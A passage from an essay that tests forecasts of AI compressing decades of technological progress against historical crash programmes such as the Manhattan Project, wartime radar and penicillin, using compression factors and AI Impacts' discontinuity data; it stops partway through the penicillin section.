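# Could AI compress decades of technological progress into a few years? The historical analogues and their limits

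## What it means to compress technological progress

Some researchers and company leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI to speed up science and engineering so much that fifty to a hundred years of technological progress would happen in about ten. Their reasoning starts from the scarcity of skilled scientists and engineers, who take many years to train and whose numbers grow slowly. If AI systems could do most of the thinking that research requires, and companies could run millions of them at once, this scarcity would no longer limit progress.

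Technological progress has sped up before, usually during a war or an emergency, and usually because a government paid for a crash programme. Such a programme gives a project exceptional money and priority to reach a set goal as fast as possible. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. It landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. These precedents are hard to use as evidence about the AI forecast because people mean different things by compressing progress, and the size of a speed-up depends heavily on what they count.

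### Two versions of the forecast

The best-known version of this claim comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would otherwise make in biology and medicine over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists. By that he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to direct laboratory experiments through a computer, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He doubts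 that AI could compress a hundred years of progress into one, mainly because experiments take time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse extended the claim to technology in general. They think "a century in a decade" is more likely than not, with the decade beginning soon after AI's total contribution to research matches that of humans. They measure a century of progress by total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual economic proxy for technology), which they assume would keep growing at 1.25% a year without AI. Over a hundred years, that would multiply productivity by about 3.5. Getting there in ten years would take growth of about 13% a year.

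MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast could come true even if Amodei's failed, because they treat overall progress as an average across fields. They allow that a century's worth could arrive with no progress at all in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough.

To convey what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Nuclear fission is discovered in mid-1926, the Manhattan Project begins that October, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.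 Because people would not think ten times faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The exercise illustrates a tenfold acceleration but isn't evidence that one can happen. It also covers far more than the productivity figure does. Its list of the century's advances includes penicillin and the transistor, but also Gödel's incompleteness theorems and second-wave feminism, which barely show up in economic statistics. The century also included the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing, so forecasting a century of progress in a decade means forecasting ten times the average pace of a period that had its own crash programmes.

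### The compression factor

The compression factor lets readers compare claims about faster progress. It is the time the progress would otherwise have taken, divided by the time it took. Fifty years of biology in five years is a factor of 10, and so is a century of technology in a decade.

Measuring compression means comparing how long the progress would have taken without the speed-up with how long it actually took. Historians can usually establish the actual time, but they can only guess at the other. They can extend the earlier trend, check what experts expected at the time, or look at similar work that nobody hurried, and these methods may give different answers.

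Cancer, one of Amodei's examples, shows how much the compression factor depends on a guess about how fast progress would have been without AI. Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for some decades, and Amodei concludes that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He suggests that AI could bring reductions of 95% or more. At a steady 2% a year, a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years, so achieving it in ten would be a factor of about 15. The true factor is higher if progress would have slowed once doctors had dealt with the easier cancers, and lower if human researchers would have found something much better along the way, but nobody can check what would have happened.

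Sometimes the baseline also includes years when little was happening. Amodei points out that biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. A faster route to CRISPR would have cut years of neglect as much as years of work.

A harder problem is deciding when to start counting. Suppose a government finishes a project in one year that would normally take ten, a compression factor of 10. But suppose the science, tools and industry behind the project had already taken thirty years to develop. Counted from the start of that groundwork, the total time fell from 40 years to 31, a factor of only 1.3. Even finishing the project overnight would have raised the factor only to 1.33 (40 divided by 30).

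Both figures are correct. The 10 measures how fast a government can finish something that science has already made possible. The 1.3 is more relevant to a forecast about a whole century, because a century is long enough to include some of the groundwork. For example, quantum theory came before the transistor, which came before the computers on which people trained neural networks. To match a century of progress in a decade, AI would have to speed up the early steps as well as the last one, unless a large stock of unused groundwork already exists. Amodei thinks biology has such a stock, and expects that hundreds of discoveries could be made by connecting what biologists already know.

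Two American studies of the 1960s illustrate how analysts can differ over how far back the groundwork for a technology goes. For *Project Hindsight* (1969), the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had teams examine twenty recent weapon systems and major pieces of equipment. They traced 710 research events behind them but counted only contributions made after the Second World War. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years from conception to use in a weapon, while some results of undirected research took twenty years or more. The National Science Foundation's study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), traced five innovations back to their beginnings, among them the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive and the electron microscope. All five originated in research with no practical mission. An analyst who looks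 back past 1945 will find a longer history than one who stops there, and therefore a smaller compression factor for any crash programme at the end.

### Projects, performance measures and whole economies

People speak of compressed progress at three levels: a single project, such as one vaccine; a single measure of performance, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic; and the technology of an entire economy, for which total factor productivity is the usual proxy. Amodei's forecast, which is about one broad field of science, falls somewhere between the second and third levels.

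A speed-up at one level doesn't guarantee much of a speed-up at the next. A crash programme can speed up one project but slow down others by taking their engineers and materials. A technology can also break a record by a wide margin without bringing much benefit. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, it ran at a loss for years, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger one. Economy-wide figures can mislead too, because when a sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it may shrink as a share of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that, for this reason, productivity growth can't simply be inferred from the average speed of progress in different fields.

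It also matters whether the progress was at the frontier, where people invent what nobody yet has, or was catch-up, where they adopt or rebuild what others have already shown to work. A country that industrialises in thirty years, when the pioneers needed ninety, has compressed the process by a factor of 3, yet the world's best technology may not have advanced at all. The country's engineers can buy machines, hire foreign experts and skip the dead ends. Most importantly, they know the goal is reachable. Both AI forecasts concern the frontier, so fast catch-up supports them only weakly.

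Crash programmes often save time in two ways. One is parallel approaches, which means trying several rival methods at once because nobody knows which will work. The other is overlapping stages, which means starting a later stage, such as building the factory, before the earlier one has finished. Both cost more money and risk wasting much of it, and neither makes any single experiment run faster. A high compression factor can therefore come from a willingness to pay for failures rather than from better or quicker thinking.

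### Jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the most systematic attempt to find sudden advances in history. Its researchers wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends, to help judge whether AI might do the same.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a technological leap in years of progress at the previous rate. In its invented example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump, or "discontinuity", is 95 years. As a compression factor, this would be 100 divided by 5, or 20. However, the five years are the gap between two records and may have little to do with how long the device took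 to build.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it amounts to at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend. In 38 trends, the group found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. The earliest is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. The others include the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons.

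The researchers had deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their frequencies as something like an upper bound. They also describe much of the data as somewhat unreliable. A more basic objection is that an analyst who is free to choose the measure, the curve and the time window can often make the same event look like a leap or like nothing special. AI Impacts' own results bear this out:

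| Event | One way of measuring | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | about 400 years, if ship size grows exponentially | 11 or 13 years, if it follows a steeper, hyperbolic curve |
| Eiffel Tower | about 10,000 years, against the tallest structures ever built | 54 years, against those standing at the time |
| Nuclear weapons | thousands of years, in energy per weight of explosive | no clear advance, in energy for the money |

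The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, cut the time needed to send a 140-character message by so much that it counts as more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable was so slow that a ship would have delivered a text of more than about 1,400 words sooner, and it broke down after about a month.

Steady improvement can also appear as a sudden jump when a technology must pass a threshold before it counts. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it lacked the range. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and when one first crossed without stopping in 1919, sixteen years of improvement entered the record for crossing speed at once, as a jump equal to about 350 years of progress on the earlier trend.

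Large jumps were also most common in measures that are poor guides to usefulness. They appeared in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as a ship's size or a building's height, but in none of the six trends closer to what the product was for. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it gives a reason not to treat a leap in one specification as a leap in technology.

The time window matters most for the AI forecasts. When two fast advances come in a row, AI Impacts generally treats the new pace as the trend and measures later points against it, so ten years of sustained rapid progress would show up as a jump or two followed by a new normal. The count of ten events therefore measures how often records jumped, and is very weak evidence of how often progress stayed fast. The investigation offers only a tentative observation about sustained progress: 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply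 at some point, and in 14 of them a change of pace coincided with a jump. One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. After physicists found a new ceramic one in 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7, almost fourteen times as fast. This is closer to what Amodei and MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind than any single record, though it concerns one property of one kind of material and the data stop in 1993.

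## The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

People who want a government to speed up a technology often point to the Manhattan Project, the American crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2020) note that American war research, including the Manhattan Project, has become a model for proposals on problems as different as clean energy and AI. The bomb also accounts for one of the large, robust jumps that AI Impacts found. It is a good first test because the records are detailed and because it was frontier progress, since nobody had built an atomic bomb before.

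### From fission to the decision to build

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, starts its account of the bomb in 1919, when Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen atoms into oxygen at Cambridge. In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, a particle in the atom's nucleus. It has no electric charge, so other nuclei don't repel it, which makes it a good projectile. From 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi fired neutrons at one element after another. He split uranium atoms without realizing it, and physicists spent the next four years trying to identify what he had made. Just before Christmas 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that the products included barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had broken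 in two and released a great deal of energy.

Those four years are the clearest case in this history where better thinking alone would have saved time, because Fermi already had the equipment and the result and lacked only the right interpretation.

A splitting uranium nucleus also throws out neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction could in principle release energy steadily, for power, or all at once, in a bomb. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein warning that Germany might be working on such a bomb, and he set up a committee on uranium. The committee received its first government money, $6,000, in February 1940.

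The work stayed small for two years, partly because leading scientists doubted a bomb was possible soon enough to matter. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Gross and Sampat recount that at least two members of the committee in charge of defence research questioned whether it should tie up first-rate physicists with something that might one day power ships. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences thought a bomb would come no earlier than 1945, and in July a second panel could not promise any immediate applications.

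A British report by the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists studying whether a bomb was feasible, changed their minds. The committee calculated that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency for civilian research, took these findings to Roosevelt in October 1941. Roosevelt approved the project on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Army took over construction that summer, and in September it put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale factories and an initial $500 million.

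By then four years had passed since the discovery of fission. The first bomb exploded two and a half years later.

### Two materials, five methods

A bomb needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain a runaway chain reaction, and in 1942 the world had only tiny laboratory samples. Physicists knew of two candidates, enriched uranium and plutonium.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom, or isotopes, which differ in weight by about one percent. Only the lighter isotope, uranium-235, can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it makes up about one atom in 140. Enriching uranium means raising that proportion. Because the two isotopes react identically, engineers can't separate them chemically and have to exploit the difference in weight. Each pass usually separates them only slightly, so the process has to be repeated many times. According to Gosling, a single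 laboratory separator of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235.

Plutonium offered a way around this problem. When the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium in a few steps. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley identified the new element in February 1941 and soon found that it splits even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the uranium and extract the plutonium. But making plutonium in quantity takes a nuclear reactor, and nobody had yet built one that worked. Physicists then called a reactor a pile, because it was a large stack of uranium and a material, such as graphite, that slows neutrons so that they cause more fission. The used uranium is also so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control from behind thick concrete.

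By May 1942 there were five methods of producing uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody could tell which would succeed. The scientists in charge recommended pursuing all five in parallel.

| Method | How it works | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps push uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, and the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily | A full-scale plant supplied partly enriched uranium from early 1945 |
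| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more | A full-scale plant produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Centrifuge | A fast-spinning cylinder drives the heavier atoms outwards | The project's leaders cancelled it in November 1942 because parts kept failing |
| Graphite reactor | Graphite slows the neutrons, and uranium-238 turns into plutonium | Three full-scale reactors produced the plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb |
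| Heavy-water reactor | As above, but with water containing a heavier form of hydrogen | The Army built heavy-water plants as a backup and made little use of them |

None of the methods for enriching uranium worked well enough alone. In 1944 Groves added another, thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. Officials had passed it over in 1940 and again in 1942, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. By early 1945 engineers were feeding slightly enriched uranium from the two diffusion plants into the electromagnetic plant, which finished the enrichment. The project could not have combined these once-competing methods if it had chosen only one of them in 1942.

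### Building before the tests were finished

On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports field. The pile ran at half a watt that day and at 200 watts ten days later. The experiment showed that a reactor could work, but according to Gross and Sampat the pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

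In his official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, available on Atomic Archive, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that making one gram of plutonium a day takes 500 to 1,500 kilowatts of power. At 200 watts, making a single gram would take 7 to 20 years. The plutonium bombs of 1945 each contained about six kilograms, which would take roughly 40,000 to 120,000 years to make at that power.

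The project now needed to scale up. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State, and designed its first reactor to run at 250 million watts, according to *B Reactor*, a page by Voices of the Manhattan Project. This was 1.25 million times the power of the Chicago pile. At full power, the reactor could do in about three weeks what would have taken the pile 70,000 years.

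A company would normally test such a process in a small pilot plant and learn from what went wrong before designing the full-size factory. In November 1942 Groves and his advisers decided to take gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the graphite reactor straight to full scale. Groves told DuPont to start on design and construction the day before Fermi's pile first ran. DuPont did build a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but it didn't start up until November 1943. That was about eight months after the company had chosen the basic design for Hanford and more than two months after work on the first reactor there had begun. The chemists had to plan a plant that would extract grams of plutonium a day from tons of uranium, using results from experiments with half a milligram. Smyth wrote that in peacetime "no engineer or scientist in his right mind" would consider scaling up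 so far in a single stage.

Overlapping these stages saved at least eight months. If DuPont had waited for the pilot reactor before choosing a design, the plutonium bomb would not have been ready until 1946.

It also caused expensive trouble. When the first section of the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four sections did not all run together until April 1944, four months late. Builders started on the half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier for it, and by mid-1944 even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it. At Hanford, the first reactor lost power and shut down within two days of starting because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers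 had fitted many spare fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought this too cautious. Loading those tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

The pilot reactor's most important result was to show that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium made in reactors. That design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another to set off the chain reaction. In the summer of 1944, tests on plutonium from Oak Ridge confirmed that reactors also produce a second plutonium isotope, which gives off stray neutrons. These would start the reaction too early, and the pieces would melt before they met. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the weapons under J. Robert Oppenheimer, dropped the plutonium gun that July. Without another design, the Hanford factory would have been useless for the war. But a small group had been working on implosion,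 in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, and a year later, on 16 July 1945, the device worked in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert.

The United States dropped an untested uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. More than 200,000 people had died as a direct result by the end of the year, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

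### How much of the work was thinking

The Manhattan Project's accounts roughly show how its effort was divided between research and construction. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, about $30 billion in 2012 money. Oak Ridge received 63% and Hanford 21%. Los Alamos, the site that dominates popular accounts, received 4%, and a separate budget line for research and development another 4%. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations.

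Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). At most a couple of thousand of these people worked at Los Alamos and its related sites. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Construction crews at Oak Ridge and Hanford lost 17 to 20% of their workers every month, so the project had to keep hiring. Wellerstein estimates that it had employed about half a million people by the end of the war, or one in every 250 Americans.

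Research in the narrow sense therefore accounted for about 8% of the total cost. The share spent on thinking could be higher, because this figure leaves out the engineers at DuPont and other contractors who designed the factories, or lower, because half of Los Alamos's spending went to buildings and equipment.

A better reason not to treat the 8% as the value of thinking is that ignorance raised the cost of construction. The gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants cost about half a billion dollars each, and Groves built both because nobody could tell him which would work. The heavy-water plants, which cost $27 million, were a backup in case graphite failed. If scientists had known the answers in advance, they could have saved a large part of this money.

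If someone had handed the US government a complete and correct theory of the bomb in December 1938, it could have skipped most of the four years of doubt, committee reports and small experiments. It would still have had to build the factories and run them until they had produced enough material, which took about two and a half years. The whole effort would therefore have shrunk from six and a half years to about two and a half, a compression factor of 2.6. The gain might have been somewhat larger, since technical problems such as the lack of a working barrier for gaseous diffusion also delayed construction, but the work would still have taken longer than a few months.

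### A jump of 7,000 years at no saving in cost

Measured by explosive power per kilogram, the bomb was one of the largest leaps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the Nagasaki design with chemical explosives going back to gunpowder, and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years. Yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given amount of explosive power:

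| Explosive | Cost of power equal to one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with a share of the project's whole cost | $111,000 |

Both findings can be true because the bomb's cost per kilogram rose about as steeply as its power. Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the strength of TNT by weight. But the bomb also cost several thousand times as much per kilogram as TNT, because the material for its core had to be produced at Oak Ridge or Hanford. An air force will pay heavily for more power per kilogram because it lets a single aircraft carry enough to destroy a city, but a mining company blasting rock would have had no reason to switch.

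The cost figures are unreliable. AI Impacts takes the price of an extra bomb, $25 million at the time, from an anecdote in which the pilot gave an admiral that figure before the Nagasaki raid. Its prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, while the atomic figure includes the whole weapon, so the comparison understates the relative cost of chemical explosives. The wartime project made the leap in power, but most of the fall in cost came later. AI Impacts estimates a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent for an American plan of 2013.

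The 7,000 years can't be turned into a meaningful compression factor, because no amount of work on chemical explosives would have produced an atomic bomb. Dividing them by the six and a half years from fission to Trinity gives a misleading factor of more than 1,000. Grace attributes the jump to a gap in nature, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and no energy source lies in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI and warns against treating the bomb as a sign that AI will arrive just as abruptly.

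### The German programme

Germany had the same physics earlier, and by the spring of 1940 it had set aside a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research. But Gosling concludes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

The decisive difference was that Germany never tried to build a bomb on an industrial scale. In the winter of 1941 to 1942, around the time Roosevelt gave his go-ahead, the German army's weapons office asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would need enormous resources and could not come soon. The army kept the research going in the laboratory and built no factories. The Velvet Rocket's blog article *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009), a weaker source, adds that Germany spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the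 bomb. If that is right, Germany could afford a very large crash programme but chose to spend the money on rockets.

Historians still argue about how hard the German physicists tried, and whether some held back on purpose. Wellerstein thinks their grasp of the theory mattered much less than the lack of an industrial programme. Cameron Reed (2025), reviewing Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the reasons the German effort failed.

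The comparison is imperfect because the Allies had other advantages. The Nazis and their allies had driven out many of the physicists who then worked on the Allied bomb, among them Frisch, Fermi and Leo Szilard, who helped Einstein with his letter. Oceans on both sides protected American factories, and the United States already had 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore in storage on Staten Island. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that knowing the physics did not lead quickly to a bomb without a government willing to gamble on factories. Fear of Germany was much of the reason the United States was willing. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that it is difficult to imagine the country investing so much without credible reports of a German project.

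### How much time the project saved

The Trinity test took place 6.6 years after the discovery of fission. It is harder to estimate how long the bomb would have taken without a crash programme.

Forecasts from the time are little help in estimating when an unhurried effort would have produced a bomb, because nearly all of them assumed an urgent one. Most were also too optimistic. The MAUD Committee forecast two years, but the work took four, and in March 1942 Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944. Other evidence gives three rough dates.

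Without wartime urgency, the earliest estimate for the first atomic bomb is 1948. In June 1945 a committee advising the US government estimated that America led the Soviet Union in production facilities by three to ten years, and a first attempt without urgency is unlikely to have been faster than a determined rival that could learn from the American success. The middle estimate is 1958, twenty years after the discovery of fission. *Project Hindsight*, the Pentagon study of how research reaches weapons, found that some results of undirected research took at least that long, and Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without looking for a weapon. The latest estimate, 1968, is a guess at what might have happened without a world war, since a government would have had much less reason to spend $2 billion on an uncertain idea. Germany's lack of progress is evidence against the earliest date, though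 wartime shortages also held its scientists back.

The table gives the compression factor for each of these dates, taken at the end of the year, and for four possible starting points.

| Counting from | Years to Trinity | Otherwise 1948 | Otherwise 1958 | Otherwise 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the neutron, 1932 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
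| Roosevelt's go-ahead, January 1942 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Approval of full-scale factories, December 1942 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 10 |

The discovery of fission is the fairest starting point for the bomb as an invention, because nobody could have planned one before it. Counting from then gives a speedup of about 1.5 to 4.6 times, with 3 as a reasonable middle estimate. The speedup reaches 10 times only if we count from Roosevelt's approval of the factories and assume that the first bomb would otherwise have come in 1968.

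## Radar, penicillin and malaria drugs in the Second World War

Before the Army took over the atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran fission research alongside many other programmes, including radar, penicillin and malaria drugs. These three had the same leaders and the same kind of contract as the early bomb work, during the same war, yet some were great successes and others produced nothing the Allies could use in time. All of them were urgent, so urgency can't explain the difference.

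### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, Bush and a few other senior scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee that would put civilian researchers to work on weapons. Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation, and his allies included the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A year later, Roosevelt expanded the committee into the OSRD, which also covered medicine.

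The agency's annual budget grew from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years. Gross and Sampat put its total spending at $536 million, a little over a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost. They estimate that this was ten to a hundred times what the federal government had previously been investing in science.

The OSRD hired universities and companies to do the research. The government had almost never paid outsiders for research before, so Bush's staff had to invent the contract. Each contract specified a problem and a due date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. Contracts typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the agency would extend them if the work went well. The agency could review a proposal within a week, and contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing. Several companies refused the first version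 of the contract because it let the government decide who would own their inventions. The agency then let most firms keep their patents if the military could use the inventions for free.

The OSRD also saved time by leaving out most basic research. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the agency's leaders, wrote that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The agency could therefore shorten only the last step, from existing science to a working product. Its progress on vaccines depended on earlier work. Scientists had established before the war that an influenza vaccine was feasible (Sampat, 2022, *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*). Two years after the agency's medical committee took up the problem, the United States could produce 10 million doses for the Army. Researchers had no such groundwork for an anthrax vaccine, which limited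 what they could do during the war.

The agency also had to rely on the existing supply of scientists. By October 1941, 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists had taken part in the agency's research, so the wartime programmes gained people largely by drawing them away from other work. The AI forecasts, by contrast, assume an enormous increase in total research effort.

### Radar

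Radar finds distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. A transmitter sends out a pulse lasting perhaps a millionth of a second, and a receiver picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the echo from an aircraft 1,000 yards away arrives after about six millionths of a second. The antenna sends the pulse out in a beam, like a searchlight, and the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target.

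A narrow radar beam lets an operator tell two nearby targets apart. For an antenna of a given size, the beam's width is proportional to the wavelength, according to *Radar*, an official American account published by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy at the end of the war. When the war began, the shortest wavelength radio engineers could use well was about a metre and a half. At ten centimetres, the same antenna would produce a beam fifteen times narrower. Alternatively, an antenna a fifteenth as wide would produce a beam as wide as the original and could fit in an aeroplane.

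In the 1930s, the US Army used microwaves, which are radio waves a few centimetres long, to detect echoes from nearby objects. But no available device could generate them with enough power to be useful. British physicists solved this problem with the cavity magnetron, a metal block in which electrons circle past a ring of hollows and produce strong microwaves, much as air blown across the top of a bottle produces a note.

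In September 1940 the British scientist Sir Henry Tizard led a mission to the United States to exchange military secrets, and brought a magnetron. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) reports that the device, which was the size of a bar of soap, produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimetres when the Americans tested it in October.

Bush's committee founded a laboratory at MIT that same month to turn the magnetron into working radar. The committee named it the Radiation Laboratory to mislead spies, since radiation research then seemed to have no military use. Work began on 10 November, several months before MIT had a final contract. By January 1941 the staff were tracking aircraft over Boston from the university's roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets to install in planes. The laboratory worked mainly on the core technology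 for its first two years, then shifted in 1943 towards helping manufacturers and supporting troops in the field.

The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to more than 4,000 staff, according to Gross and Sampat, though MIT Lincoln Laboratory, one of its successors, gives a peak of 3,500. Its staff developed over 100 radar systems, including sets for ships, aircraft and anti-aircraft guns.

An earlier American project offers a rough comparison. Robert Page started work on pulse radar at the Naval Research Laboratory in January 1934, and Navy officials saw it detect aircraft in June 1936, nearly two and a half years later. The Radiation Laboratory reached a similar stage with microwaves in about two months, which would be a compression factor of around 14. But Page and his colleagues had to work out how to generate short pulses, keep them from overwhelming the receiver, and display the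 echoes. The Radiation Laboratory started with these solutions and the magnetron. Page's group was also tiny, and received its first money specifically for radar, $100,000, only in 1935. A fairer comparison would be with an unhurried laboratory that had a magnetron in 1940, but no such laboratory existed.

The Radiation Laboratory sped up the engineering of radar. Its physicists already understood the principles, but they had trouble making the parts of each system work together and survive in the field. Gross and Sampat note that radar, unlike the atomic bomb, needed few parallel approaches and followed a more usual sequence from development to testing to manufacture. The laboratory saved time by putting most of the experts in one place, sending staff to the factories and the front, and correcting designs as problems were reported.

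Research was again a small part of the cost. The OSRD spent roughly $130 million on radar research, and the armed forces bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment, over twenty times as much. Adding the research that the Army, the Navy and private companies did themselves would narrow the gap, but most of the money would still have gone to equipment.

Good radar also had to be part of a working air defence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) concludes that in 1939 German and American prototypes were better than almost all British sets. But of the three countries, only Britain had a working air defence, because it had built a system for analysing radar reports and quickly directing fighters towards the bombers. Germany then fell behind in the technology too, partly because its agencies competed with one another. The German navy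 never told the air force about its highly effective early-warning radar.

### Natural penicillin

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes. He published the finding in 1929 and showed that the active substance, penicillin, did not harm animals. He stopped working on it because it broke down easily and he could not produce it in quantity.

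A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified penicillin about ten years after its discovery. According to Jain's *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination* (2025), they needed 300 glass flasks to make one gram of powder. By the spring of 1941 they had treated five patients, all with severe infections that other drugs had failed to cure. Three survived. Another improved, then relapsed and died when the supply ran out.

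Bush later wrote that penicillin could have arrived ten years earlier if anyone had made enough effort. If he was right, neglect caused much of the delay, as with CRISPR, and a peacetime government could have gained much of the same benefit by making that effort in 1930.

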